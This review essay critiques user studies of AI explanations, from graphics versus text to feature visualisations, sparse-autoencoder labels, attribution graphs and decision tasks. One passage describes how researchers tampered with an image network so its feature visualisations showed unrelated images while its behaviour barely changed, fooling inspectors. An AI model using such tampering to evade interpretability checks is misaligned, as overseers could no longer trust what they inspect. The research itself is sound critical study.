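These choices were reasonable for studies of checking, since they let the researchers control where the errors were, and people who use chatbots often need to know only whether one answer is right. But a test of understanding would have to use a model's own answers and rationales, show the rationales to some people as graphs and to others as text, and then ask everyone to predict the model's answers to new questions. Neither study asked for such predictions. Even in such a test, a graph could be no more faithful than the rationale behind it, and a second model that redraws the rationale may introduce mistakes.

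### Graphics and text about how a system works

Other researchers have used graphics to explain the system itself. In most of these studies people did better with text, though the tests tended to favour text.

Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, showed 293 people, mostly students, mocked-up screens from a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. One group saw only the app's output. Another also read a short explanation, for example that the real temperature could differ from the forecast by some number of degrees. A third group saw the same information as a graphic, such as a shaded band around the temperature line. Participants rated how well they understood each app and chose which of four descriptions of how it worked was most accurate.

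People who had read text picked the right description 13 percentage points more often than people who had seen graphics, and 24 points more often than people who had seen no explanation. The graphics group did not do significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.073). People also felt they understood the apps better with text than with graphics, and were more satisfied with the text. But neither group felt it understood the apps better than the group that had seen no explanation. Felt and actual understanding were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13.

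The four descriptions were in words, which gave the text group an advantage. Someone who has just read that the forecast can be off by a few degrees only has to recognise the same idea in another sentence, while someone who has seen a shaded band has to put it into words first. Hein and colleagues raise the related possibility that people store this sort of knowledge in verbal form.

The study's own scenario suggests a fairer test. Participants imagined using the weather app to decide whether to leave a friend's lemon tree outside overnight, when the tree can't survive temperatures of 0° or below. If the forecast is 2° and may be off by 3°, a reader of the text has to subtract 3 from 2 to find that the tree could freeze, while a reader of the graphic can see the band cross the zero line. Here the diagram's structure matches the problem, but the researchers didn't measure what people would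 do with the tree. The study also can't show what people learn from using an app, since nobody used one.

Delarue and colleagues compared three explanations of a book recommendation. They first interviewed 12 people about a graph that linked readers to the books they had rated. The interviewees wanted to know more about the books, such as their genre and author, and some couldn't tell how close they were to the other readers. The researchers therefore redesigned the graph to show only books, linking those that had readers in common and using colours to show similar characteristics.

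In the main study, 66 people each saw three explanations: this graph, a bar chart of feature attributions, and a sentence saying, for example, that *Howl's Moving Castle* was similar to three books they had read. The graph was the favourite, with 29 people ranking it first and only 13 ranking it last. Yet people scored higher on "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the graph (p = 0.046), and there was no significant difference in how well they felt they understood.

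Calling this score "objective" overstates what it measures. People rated how far they agreed with three statements. One was that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to their earlier choices, which the explanatory sentence had just told them. Another was that preferences shared with other readers "only counted a little". The links in the graph stood for shared readers, so a person who read the graph correctly had good reason to disagree. Delarue and colleagues describe the score as the average of the ratings, so if they didn't reverse that item, people lost points for understanding the graph. The result is therefore weak evidence that the graph taught people less, but it is still a good example of people preferring a format without giving better answers after using it.

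*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) also found that people gave higher ratings to their understanding of explanations, and their trust in them, when the explanations were in text instead of charts. The study used explanations for a tool that estimates cancer risk, and these results are ratings rather than test scores. The format often made more difference to the ratings than the choice between two explanation methods.

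The thesis *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) reports the most systematic comparison of diagrams with text. The learned systems were small neural networks that predicted either a person's weight category or a defendant's risk of reoffending. The 280 participants saw feature attributions, rules, counterfactuals or no explanation, and each type of explanation came as either a bulleted list or a bar graphic.

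One rule, for example, was that the network would predict "obese" with 90% confidence for a person who had a family history of obesity, was aged 23 to 26 and did no physical activity. The graphic used three stacked bars to show the confidence growing from 50% with family history alone to 71% with age added and 90% with all three. The list gave the same conditions and figures in words.

Participants then ticked the features that they thought the network had used. Delaunay scored their choices in two ways:

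precision = ticked features that the explanation named ÷ all ticked features

recall = ticked features that the explanation named ÷ all features that the explanation named

Someone who read the rule above and ticked family history, physical activity and calorie counting would have a precision of 2/3, because calorie counting wasn't in the rule, and a recall of 2/3, because they didn't tick age.

In the weight task, text gave better recall for attributions and rules, while graphics gave better recall for counterfactuals. This pattern did not appear in the reoffending task, and the display had no significant effect on precision in either task. Each combination had only 20 people, and the pattern appeared on one measure in one of two tasks, so it needs repeating before anyone designs an interface around it. The type of explanation affected precision much more clearly than the display did. In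 the weight task, people who had read rules had a median precision of about 0.9, while people who had read counterfactuals did no better than people with no explanation, at about 0.3. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a counterfactual may name only two features, and any other feature a person ticks counts as a mistake even if the network used it.

Graphics did make people more confident in the weight task. Delaunay treats this as trust in the system, but the question was about people's confidence in their own prediction after they had seen the network's. The questionnaire about trust in the system showed no difference between text and graphics. How well people felt they understood the network did not correlate with how well they identified the features.

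Precision and recall measure how well people read the explanation, whether or not it is true. If LIME wrongly named age as important, a participant who copied "age" would get full marks. Delaunay suggests asking people to reproduce the network's behaviour on other examples, or to say what it would do if a detail of a case changed. Such questions might change the ranking, since counterfactuals are meant to answer what-if questions, and their readers did badly when asked to list features.

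## Pictures and labels for the parts inside a network

A neural network is made of many small parts called units. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. In a larger version of the bank's loan system, one unit might compute something close to income − 2 × debt and another might combine that with rent, although no engineer planned either. Someone who knew what all the units did might be able to predict what the network would do, even on unusual inputs.

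In an image network, researchers usually treat each pattern detector as one unit. The network applies the detector across the whole picture, and researchers average its output over all positions. One unit might have a high activation for feathers and another for yellow and black stripes. Training doesn't label the units, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one detects.

### How to make a picture of a unit

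The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to run the network on thousands of photographs and keep the ones that activate the unit most. But features often occur together in photographs. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs don't show which of the two the unit detects.

Feature visualisation makes an artificial image instead. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The plain version of this process produces noisy, meaningless patterns, so developers add a penalty for images that look unnatural:

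image = the x with the highest value of activation(x) − λ × penalty(x)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The most widely used method, which Olah and colleagues published in 2017, constrains the image differently. It favours coarse patterns over fine ones and repeatedly shifts and rotates the image, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain. Some of the resulting image's clarity comes from these constraints rather than from what activates the unit, and it is hard to tell how much.

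### Recognising what activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these pictures help people. Participants saw reference images for one unit of Inception V1, an image classifier, and had to pick which of two new photographs activated that unit very strongly. The other photograph activated it very little.

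The ten people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic and 92% of the time when they were photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. When the 23 people in a second experiment had a single reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% of the time with a photograph. People who knew this kind of network well did no better than people who didn't.

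So people learned something from the synthetic pictures, though less than they would have from a search through photographs. The comparison may favour photographs slightly, because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues also made the test easy by taking the two new images from the extremes of each unit's range, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that people could tell which of two ordinary pictures activates a unit more.

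*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) later applied this kind of test to 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people. Greater scale alone did not make units easier to interpret.

### Predicting what a change will do

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder task. Both new images were copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference image, or none.

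| Reference images, or simple rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | about 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the key part | 66–67% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose main object is uncovered | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, and none helped reliably more than another. People could have achieved more than half of the gain above 50% by following a simple rule, without any reference images. Lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers who designed the test did only slightly better than the online participants.

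Suppose a unit detects dogs' eyes and its reference images all show dogs. In the first test, the choice might be between a dog and a bus, and anyone who has noticed the dogs will pick correctly, even if they think the unit detects ears. In the covering test, both copies show the same dog, with a square over an eye in one and over an ear in the other, so someone who knows only that the unit has something to do with dogs has to guess.

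A clerk who has seen only the bank's ideal applicant, with a huge income and no debt, is in the same position. The clerk could choose between a rich applicant without debts and a poor one with large debts, but couldn't tell whether an applicant would gain more by earning 5 more or by owing 3 less. Under the loan formula, the first change adds 5 points and the second adds 6. The ideal applicant shows that more income and less debt are better, but not how much each one matters. Similarly, a feature visualisation shows where the activation is highest, but not how fast it falls as the image changes.

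Better pictures may still help. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO, a method that fixes the balance of coarse and fine detail at the average for real photographs and adjusts only how the patterns line up. They recruited 191 people for a covering test on three networks and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for the analysis.

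MACO pictures doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no pictures, which would raise a 60% chance of being right to 75%. Without the mask that fades less important areas, MACO pictures multiplied the odds by 2.5. The 2017 method did not do significantly better than no pictures.

The units in this study came from the networks' output layers, so each one stood for a class of object, such as hot dogs or peacocks. A MACO picture may have helped just by showing people which object to look for, in which case the words "hot dog" would have worked as well. Fel and colleagues had no group that read the class names or saw photographs, so the study can't rule this out. It also can't show whether MACO pictures would help with units in the middle of a network, which have no such names.

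The placement of the squares also matters a lot. In a pilot with 42 people, one square often fell on the background, and people without pictures were right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

*VITAL* (2025) reports further improvements from a newer method. In the main parts of its user study, people rated how well a picture matched a word or a set of photographs. Such ratings show that people can recognise what is in the picture, but they don't test whether anyone can predict the effect of a change.

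### When the picture is wrong

A picture can be easy to recognise and still misrepresent the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing what the unit does on relevant inputs. They did this by adding a few units to Inception V1. One added unit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The circuit then passes on the activation of a feather unit for photographs, or of a donut unit for synthetic images. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in ordinary photographs, but its feature visualisation, which is a synthetic image, shows a donut.

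Researchers modified a network slightly so that its visualisations showed the Mona Lisa. When they altered every visualisation in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside inspector who relied on the visualisations could be completely misled.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that such tampering may rarely be plausible, so they also checked an unaltered network. If a picture for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the picture's activations were about as different from those of cat photographs as were those of photographs of other things. The resemblance increased only in the last third. This is good evidence that the network processes the pictures differently from photographs. People may still learn something from the pictures,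 since one that the network processes unusually may still show roughly the right object.

The paper's theoretical argument is more general. A feature visualisation tries to find the input where a function is highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest. Even someone who knew both inputs exactly, and the activation at each, might not be able to predict anything in between. Here are two loan systems that score applicants from 0 to 100.

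| Applicant | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest income, no debt | 100 | 100 |
| No income, highest debt | 0 | 0 |
| Highest income, highest debt | 90 | 10 |

Both systems are weighted sums. System A gives 90 points for income and 10 for low debt, and system B does the reverse. Their best and worst applicants are identical, so a clerk who has seen only those two applicants can't tell the systems apart and would be badly wrong about one system's result for the third.

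Geirhos and colleagues prove a version of this for several classes of function, including neural networks. If people always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, they can never be wrong by more than

(highest − lowest) ÷ 2

According to the theorem, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error than this. For any unit and any way of reading its images, another possible unit has the same images and gives an error at least this large on some input. The guarantee improves only with strong extra knowledge. For example, if the clerk knew that the score was a straight-line function of income alone, the two extreme applicants would determine it completely.

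This is compatible with people scoring 82% in the first test, because the theorem is about the worst case over all possible units and inputs, while the experiments measured averages over particular units and photographs. A clerk who assumes that income helps and debt hurts will be right about many pairs of applicants under either system. Similarly, someone who sees feathers in a unit's picture and expects other feathers to activate it will often be right, because real networks often behave that way. But a good average doesn't guarantee that people can predict any particular unit. In Zimmermann and colleagues' covering test, people did clearly worse than chance on one.

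### Labels for features in language models

Researchers who study language models mostly use written labels instead of pictures. A single unit in these models often activates strongly for several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a list that may contain a million. Each feature is a pattern across many units. Because the features are an approximation of the model and not parts of it, a label can describe a feature correctly and still be wrong about the model.

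A person, or more often now another language model, labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and writing down what they have in common, such as "harmful requests". A language model then checks the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. This is forward simulation applied to one part of a system, again with a language model in place of a person.

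A label can fit all of a feature's examples and still be a poor guide to when the feature will be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 texts that activated each feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, but 82 of them were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

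Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so a poor match to the examples doesn't explain the failures. Even a perfect description of the examples would therefore lead people to expect activity that doesn't occur.

Still, 82 out of 1,347 is only 6%, so this problem is uncommon among the features that look interpretable. It may be more common among the rest. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and dropped about 80%, because the features were too rarely active or weren't active on shortened versions of their own examples. They acknowledge that this may have favoured simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity fell as the list of features got longer.

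### What a label says about steering

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + c × feature

A positive *c* strengthens the feature and a negative *c* suppresses it. Predicting the result is much like the covering test, because people have to know how the feature affects the output, not just which inputs activate it.

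Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe a label that leads to the wrong prediction. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, was active mostly on text where the model pointed out that it was an AI, so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". Strengthening the feature to the highest setting eliminated the disclaimers, although a reader of the label would expect more of them. Before steering, the model had given one in 87.5% of its answers about its identity. At half the highest setting, it often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a fluent voice that spoke as "we".

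A feature's effect can also depend on other features. When the researchers suppressed any one of three features in Qwen, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup, but it filled the recipe with placeholder words when they suppressed all three. Checking each feature's label separately would not have revealed this, even if all three labels were accurate.

It is unclear how common such surprises are. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent change of voice, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say this is because the text had already become incoherent at the settings where a change would have appeared. They also cite several earlier studies in which labels based on inputs failed to capture a feature's effect on outputs, so the evidence for the general problem isn't limited to this one feature.

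### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features work together on one prompt. Each box is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. The graph comes from the model's internal calculations, not its written reasoning. A standard example uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make the model write "Austin".

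The real graph is much messier. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) puts the usual number of features for a short prompt at 600 to 5,000, and cites a report that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. To make the graph readable, researchers group the features and label each group, for example "Texas" or "say Austin". The simple story about Dallas therefore depends partly on how they chose the groups.

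Several recent papers automate this work and compare the results with human labels. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models use the labels for eight groups of units to predict which words in the prompt activate each group and how the group affects the possible next words. The table shows the average correlation between these predictions and the true values.

| Labels | What activates the group | What the group does to the output |
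|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Written by language models | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Human labels were clearly worse for effects than for causes, which fits the results on steering. The comparison with machine labels is less fair, because *ADAG* generates candidate labels and keeps whichever scores best on the same measure. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) also found that machine-made groups were as interpretable as human ones on automatic measures. Their method recovered the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

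Birardi and Paulo tested groups of features by suppressing those with labels for one state, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random sets of features of the same size and 4.2% when they chose the most influential features and ignored the labels. On the one graph that people had also labelled, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human groups for 38.

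These labels clearly pick out features that matter for the answer. But for each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, such as the city alone or the city and the state, adjusted the strength if the first attempt failed, and counted the best result. They did the same for random sets, so the comparison is fair, but someone who had only read the graph wouldn't know which combination or strength to use. The success rate varied between subjects, from 77.8% for questions about who wrote a book to 18.9% for questions about who painted a picture.

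### The missing human tests

None of these results show whether studying an attribution graph helps a person predict the model better. Only one published study seems to have given people such a graph and tested their comprehension. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a website with three kinds of analysis of a language model, including an attribution graph with an AI-written explanation beside it. Eighteen computer science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Students new to language models averaged 95% over the whole test, and the most experienced students answered every question correctly.

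Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped beginners catch up. However, the study had no group without the explanations, and the test was so easy that beginners missed fewer than one of the nine questions on average, which would have made any difference hard to detect. In interviews, students said the main graph overwhelmed them, and they often relied on the person running the session for context. The questions tested whether students understood the displays, not whether they could predict what the model would do next.

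In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much explanations of this kind improve people's predictions of a model's behavior, and how many more of its errors they help people fix. They note that such studies are expensive, and warn that judging methods by how understandable their results are can reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

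For the Dallas prompt, researchers could show the graph to some people and only the prompt and answer to others, then ask everyone what the model will write if the "Texas" group is suppressed. Asking about a city in another state would have the baseline problem, since many people know the state capitals and could answer without the graph.

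## Experiments in which people make their own decisions with the system

A loan clerk who works with a learned system uses it to help decide whether an applicant should get a loan. Like most people who work with such systems, the clerk isn't trying to predict its output. A decision task puts people in the clerk's position. They see the system's recommendation and its explanation on the screen, but they can follow the recommendation without reading the explanation, or ignore both. In a prediction test, people can hardly avoid thinking about the system, because the correct answer is whatever the system outputs.

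The two tests also require different knowledge. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) identifies three things that researchers have measured and called understanding.

| What the person understands | The question for the clerk |
|---|---|
| The task | Will this applicant repay the loan? |
| The model | Will the system approve this applicant? |
| The model's errors | Is the system wrong about this applicant? |

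A prediction test measures how well people understand the model, but good lending decisions depend on how well they understand the task and the model's errors. Chen argues that explanations alone can teach people about the model, but can improve their understanding of the task or the errors only if they also use their own intuition. For example, an explanation might show the clerk that the system ignores savings, but this helps the clerk find bad refusals only if the clerk already knows that people with savings are more likely to repay.

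### Judging the fat in a meal

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of test with the same simulated AI. People saw 24 photographs of meals. For each, the AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right 75% of the time.

For half the meals, the explanation was four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and in another, apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

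In the prediction version, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision version, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| Measure | Predicting: examples | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
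|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers, all meals | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted what the AI would do trusted and preferred the examples more, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists more, although the differences in rated trust were only 0.15 and 0.24 of a point. People who made their own decisions felt they understood both kinds of explanation equally well. Those who predicted the AI weren't asked how well they understood them.

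The two explanations tied on objective scores in the prediction version. In the decision version they also tied across all meals, but examples did better by 15 points on meals where the AI was wrong (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tests did not predict the results of the decision task. That is true of what people trusted and preferred. For performance, the prediction test did not show the difference found in the decision task, but the explanation that did worse there did not score higher in the prediction test.

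This prediction test was also unlikely to detect much. People knew the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%, 11 points better than people did. The test had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation taught people anything. Both may have been useless, so the tie between them is weak evidence against prediction tests in general.

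The explanations differed slightly between the two versions, because those in the decision version also included the AI's recommendation. This might account for some of the change in people's opinions. The change probably wasn't due to chance, since Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

The explanations helped people decide correctly. People without any AI were right 46% of the time, those with only its recommendation 68%, and those who also had explanations 74%. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, so the explanations brought people roughly up to the level of the AI alone.

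### Effort, and the effect of thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. In the prediction version, people had to use the explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, so they preferred the examples. In the decision version, they could accept the recommendation without checking the list. A long list might also make the AI look competent to someone who doesn't check it.

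One result from the prediction version fits this account. After each meal, people said whether the AI had based its decision on appropriate examples or ingredients. When it hadn't, they still said yes 47% of the time for examples and 50% for ingredients. So wrong ingredients were about as easy to notice as wrong examples when people had a reason to look. But it is still a guess that people skipped the lists in the decision version, because the researchers didn't measure effort there.

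Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision version in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Although these participants were making decisions, their opinions matched those of people who did the prediction version. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made participants study them.

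The group was small, and graduate students in a lab differ from online workers in other ways. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that these participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result. Still, if thinking aloud changes how people read, it also affects findings from other studies, such as the reading strategies in CoAX and CoXAM, which came from students who were thinking aloud. People at work may read explanations less carefully or not at all.

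### The case for keeping prediction tests

Stronger evidence that prediction and decision can diverge comes from an experiment in which the same people did both. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that was a weighted sum, like the loan formula. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its weights or only its output. For each of 12 apartments, they guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and then made their own estimate of the sale price.

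People who saw a model with just two weights were best at predicting its prices. They didn't follow those prices more closely than other people did, though doing so would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't.

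In a later experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. The disadvantage probably arose because people who were looking at the weights didn't notice that the apartment was unusual. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, so this evidence is much firmer than the result about meals.

Defenders of prediction tests reply that a person must understand a system before they can work well with it. Baer and colleagues accept that success on a prediction test may not carry over to decisions, but call prediction a "minimal requirement". If explanations don't help people predict a system under controlled conditions, they are unlikely to help with decisions in practice. Bin Rawshan and colleagues likewise treat understanding an AI's outputs as necessary for teamwork with it, and as a basis for auditing or improving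 it.

People don't need to be able to predict an AI's recommendations to reject one. For example, they can reject a recommendation when they notice that the AI has mistaken churros for fries. In the meals study, examples helped people catch errors but didn't help them predict the AI's recommendations any better than lists did.

A better reason to keep prediction tests is that some people need to predict what a system will do. An auditor may have to predict how the bank's system will treat a kind of applicant who hasn't applied yet, and a good record of lending decisions wouldn't show that the auditor can do this. Prediction tests can also help explain bad decisions. People who saw the two-weight apartment model could predict its output well, so a poor understanding of the model probably doesn't explain why they failed to correct it.

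Switching to decision tasks would not make people's opinions of explanations more informative. In the decision version of the meals study, people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer errors. Hase and Bansal found that ratings of explanations also did not indicate how well people performed in prediction tests.

### Knowing how a writing assistant works

The studies described so far varied what people saw beside each output. In April 2026, Rismani and colleagues instead taught people about a system and then watched them use it. The 48 participants, who knew little about AI writing tools, had 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. They could press a key to get up to five suggestions for how to continue, and could type instructions to steer them. The suggestions came from a version of GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, and the researchers had it put one spelling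 or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant worked, meant to give them a structural mental model. For example, the longer video explained that the program filters a language model's suggestions and shows only some of them. It also showed how different opening sentences lead to different suggestions.

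A quiz confirmed that people had learned from the longer video. For instance, 79% of the structural group knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the functional group. But five of the 24 people in the structural group got a basic question about whether the assistant relied on AI at all wrong, while everyone in the functional group got it right. The researchers think these five misread the question.

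The researchers expected the structural group to control the assistant more actively and write better letters.

| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions, per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 | no |
| Suggestions accepted, per request | 65% | 69% | no |
| Share of the letter that people typed themselves | 61% | 58% | no |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 15% | 23% | no (p = 0.084) |
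| Accepted suggestions with a planted mistake, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | yes (p = 0.015) |

The groups also edited the suggestions about equally and gave a similar number of instructions, though a few people in the structural group wrote more detailed ones. The clearest difference was that the structural group's letters had more mistakes per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant difference.

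Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the longer video made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. Their questionnaire didn't ask directly about trust. The structural group did find the assistant easier to use, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the five opinions tested. Both groups mostly disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, which means few people can have trusted the assistant's grammar.

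Language may explain some of the result, because English was the native language of 67% of the functional group but only 42% of the structural group. When the researchers took this into account, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They didn't report the same check for the Grammarly scores. A pilot study with eight people had found the opposite difference, with planted mistakes in 22% of the suggestions the functional group accepted and 11% of those the structural group accepted.

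Both groups were fairly careful. People who paid no attention to grammar would have picked suggestions with mistakes about 40% of the time, far more often than either group did. A structural model probably doesn't make people worse at catching errors, but there is also no sign that it made them better. That isn't surprising, because knowing that a program filters its suggestions doesn't help anyone notice that a verb disagrees with its subject. The programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't open certain files is different, because a more accurate mental model would directly change what they do.

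### Accepting or rejecting a chatbot's answer

Chatbot users often have to decide whether to believe an answer they can't check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) recreated this situation with questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the maths, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

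Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the model's answer. The other four also saw either the model's full step-by-step reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
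| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's main measure is false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, false trust was 54.0 ÷ (75.0 + 54.0) = 41.9% when people saw the full reasoning. It was lowest, at 40.9%, when they saw arguments for and against, and highest, at 47.3%, when they saw the answer alone.

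In the table, the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, which doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. They conclude the same about one-sided arguments, which did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the rise for wrong answers was under 4 points, and each figure in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.

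By the same figures, arguments for and against helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The summary did too, by smaller margins, although the paper describes the arguments as the only explanation that did both. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and questions, people with both arguments made more correct judgements than people with no explanation (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). These are two of 15 comparisons, and the p-values were not corrected for that number. A simpler comparison between both arguments and no explanation gives a gain of 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

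Showing people arguments for and against is promising, but showing them full reasoning helped just as much overall. Which is better depends on how often the model is wrong. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, about 72% of their judgements would be correct with full reasoning (0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0) and about 66% with arguments for and against.

People's opinions were misleading here as well. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so it could not have recorded how DeepSeek R1 reached it. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, so finding the reasoning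 hard to follow may have been a useful warning.

### What a decision reveals about a mental model

A clerk who accepts every recommendation can make as many correct decisions as one who knows lending well but ignores the system. Scoring decisions on right and wrong recommendations separately would distinguish them, because the first clerk accepts every mistake, but it wouldn't show that the second clerk understands the system. In the study of exam questions, people who saw no explanation but said they already knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for people who said they couldn't solve the problem.

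A decision is better evidence of a person's mental model of the system when their knowledge of the task can't explain the decision. For example, a clerk who can't value farmland but has learned that the system often misjudges farmers might send farmers' applications to a specialist and accept the system's advice on everyone else. The clerk would be unlikely to do this without a fairly sound idea of where the system fails, but may not know why it fails there.

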